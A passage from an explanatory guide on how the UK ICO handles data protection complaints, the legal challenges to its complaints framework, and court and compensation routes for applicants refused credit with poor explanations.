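The UK's ICO issues few fines for data protection breaches compared with the number of complaints it receives. It received nearly 40,000 complaints in 2025 and issued two fines, according to *We’re challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026) by Good Law Project, a campaign group that brings legal cases. Over six years, the group counted more than 220,000 complaints and an average of fewer than seven fines a year. These figures cover every subject, so at most two fines in 2025 can have concerned the explanation of credit refusals. They exclude reprimands and informal action.

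In its best-known case against a credit reference agency, the ICO ordered Experian in 2020 to change how it used people's data for marketing and what it told them. A tribunal overturned most of the order in 2023, and the ICO lost its appeal in 2024. That experience may have made the ICO more cautious about agencies, but it is little guide to how a case on an unexplained refusal would end.

In November 2025, more than 70 civil liberties groups, academics and legal experts called for an investigation into a "collapse in enforcement activity" at the ICO (Dissent, 2025, *UK privacy regulator has seen ‘collapse in enforcement activity,’ rights coalition says*). They were particularly concerned about public bodies, so their criticism applies less directly to banks.

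The ICO has changed how it handles complaints. Under its *Data protection framework*, published in February 2026, it investigates each complaint "to the extent appropriate" and records some for information only. It is more likely to look closely at a complaint that involves serious harm, many people, vulnerable people or data that people have no practical choice but to provide.

The ICO grades harm as low, moderate or high, as explained in ICO's *Harm in complaints*. Its published examples suggest how it might treat a refused applicant:

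| The ICO's example | Level of harm | A comparable credit case |
|---|---|---|
| An employer answers an access request two days late, leaves out a document, then apologises and supplies it | Low | A bank sends a vague explanation and replaces it with a proper one when the applicant complains |
| An organisation wrongly tells a potential employer that someone has a conviction, and corrects this within a month | Moderate | A lender reports a false default, and a bank refuses a card before the lender corrects it |
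| The same mistake costs the person their job | Possibly high | The false default costs the applicant a mortgage |

If an applicant complains only that the bank's letter was unhelpful, the ICO may therefore just keep the complaint on file. Applicants should describe any lasting consequences, enclose the bank's reply, and say if it looks like a standard letter sent to other applicants too.

Baker McKenzie reports that the ICO will also look more closely at an organisation after twelve complaints in a month. The ICO's consultation had given six complaints in two months as an example, so the final threshold is four times as high per month. A large bank with a defective refusal template could still reach it, but a small lender probably would not.

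Good Law Project and Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, threatened legal action over the framework in June 2026. Their lawyers, Mishcon de Reya, set out the case in *Proposed Claim for Judicial Review* (2026), a letter on behalf of Open Rights Group's director, Jim Killock. The letter accepts that the ICO can decide how far to investigate a complaint, but argues that it cannot refuse to investigate one altogether, and that sorting complaints is different from investigating them.

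In the leading UK judgment, *R (Delo) v Information Commissioner*, the Court of Appeal held that the Commissioner must receive and consider every complaint but has "a broad discretion" over further investigation. He does not have to decide whether the organisation broke the law, and may instead say how likely it is to have done so. Mishcon de Reya infers that the Commissioner must at least investigate enough to form that view. This is a strong argument against closing a complaint without saying anything about its merits. But the Court also accepted that an "outcome" can include ending work on one complaint while using it in a wider inquiry into an industry.

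Harm is only one of several criteria the ICO applies to complaints, so a complaint about moderate harm could still qualify because it affects many people. Good Law Project therefore goes too far when it says that the ICO shelves complaints if it rates the harm as low or moderate. Open Rights Group makes a stronger criticism in *ORG response to Consultation on the ICO’s approach to data protection complaint*, where it objects to making investigation depend on the ICO's own strategic priorities. An individual's right to an explanation is no weaker when the regulator is busy with another subject.

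The ICO told the two groups that its initial sorting counts as an investigation and that it has "exclusive discretion" over its resources. A spokesperson said complaints were at a record high and the ICO had to focus on those with the greatest risk of harm, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints*. The ICO had forecast 45,000 to 55,000 complaints for 2025/26. In *The overall approach*, its response to the consultation, the ICO promised to meet its legal duties but would not guarantee a detailed investigation of every case.

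The ICO's resources are under pressure, but that does not determine what the law requires. A complaint to the ICO is therefore worth making, but a refused applicant should not rely on it alone.

### Going to court

An applicant can sue the bank or the agency without first complaining to the authority. In the UK, section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lets a court order an organisation to comply with data protection law, for example by answering an access request properly. EU applicants have a similar right under Article 79 of the EU GDPR. Litigation takes time and can be expensive, so it makes most sense when the bank has plainly ignored a request or the applicant has lost money.

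*Farley v Paymaster* gives some support to UK applicants who rely on EU rulings. The Court of Appeal said that a court would need "sufficiently compelling legal reasons" to depart from the CJEU's interpretation where Parliament has kept the same wording. Parliament has kept the wording of Article 15(1)(h), so it is harder for a UK bank to dismiss *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The bank could reply that the Court of Appeal meant "settled" case law, and that one judgment on explanations is not enough to settle the law.

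### Compensation under Article 82

Article 82 of both GDPRs entitles a person to compensation for damage caused by a breach, whether material (financial loss) or non-material (which can include distress). In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the CJEU held that the person must prove the damage and show that the breach caused it, but that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. In *Farley*, the Court of Appeal likewise rejected a seriousness threshold for the UK.

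Causation is the main obstacle for a refused applicant seeking compensation for a poor explanation, because the failure to explain did not cause the refusal. Suppose someone is refused a card at 22% interest and has to borrow £2,000 elsewhere for six months at 35%, paying about £130 more in interest. They cannot recover that money just because the bank's letter was vague, since a clear letter would not have got them the card. They might recover losses that a proper explanation would have prevented, such as the cost of acting on a false reason.

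If wrong data led to the refusal, the applicant has a better claim for the extra interest, but still has to show that correct data would have led to approval. In the invented scorecard example, the applicant would have been five points short even with correct data, so the card issuer that misreported the payment could argue that the application would have failed anyway. A counterfactual explanation from the bank can therefore help an applicant decide whether a claim for compensation is worth bringing.

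The company sued can also escape liability by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. A bank might use this defence if the error was in the agency's data, but the defence is much weaker once the applicant has sent proof of the error and the bank has ignored it.

Awards so far have been modest, such as €1,000 in Bamberg and €3,000 in Bayreuth, which SCHUFA said it would appeal. Applicants who want compensation should keep the refusal letter, the bank's replies, any more expensive credit agreement and a note of the time they spent, because without these records they may prove a breach and still receive nothing.
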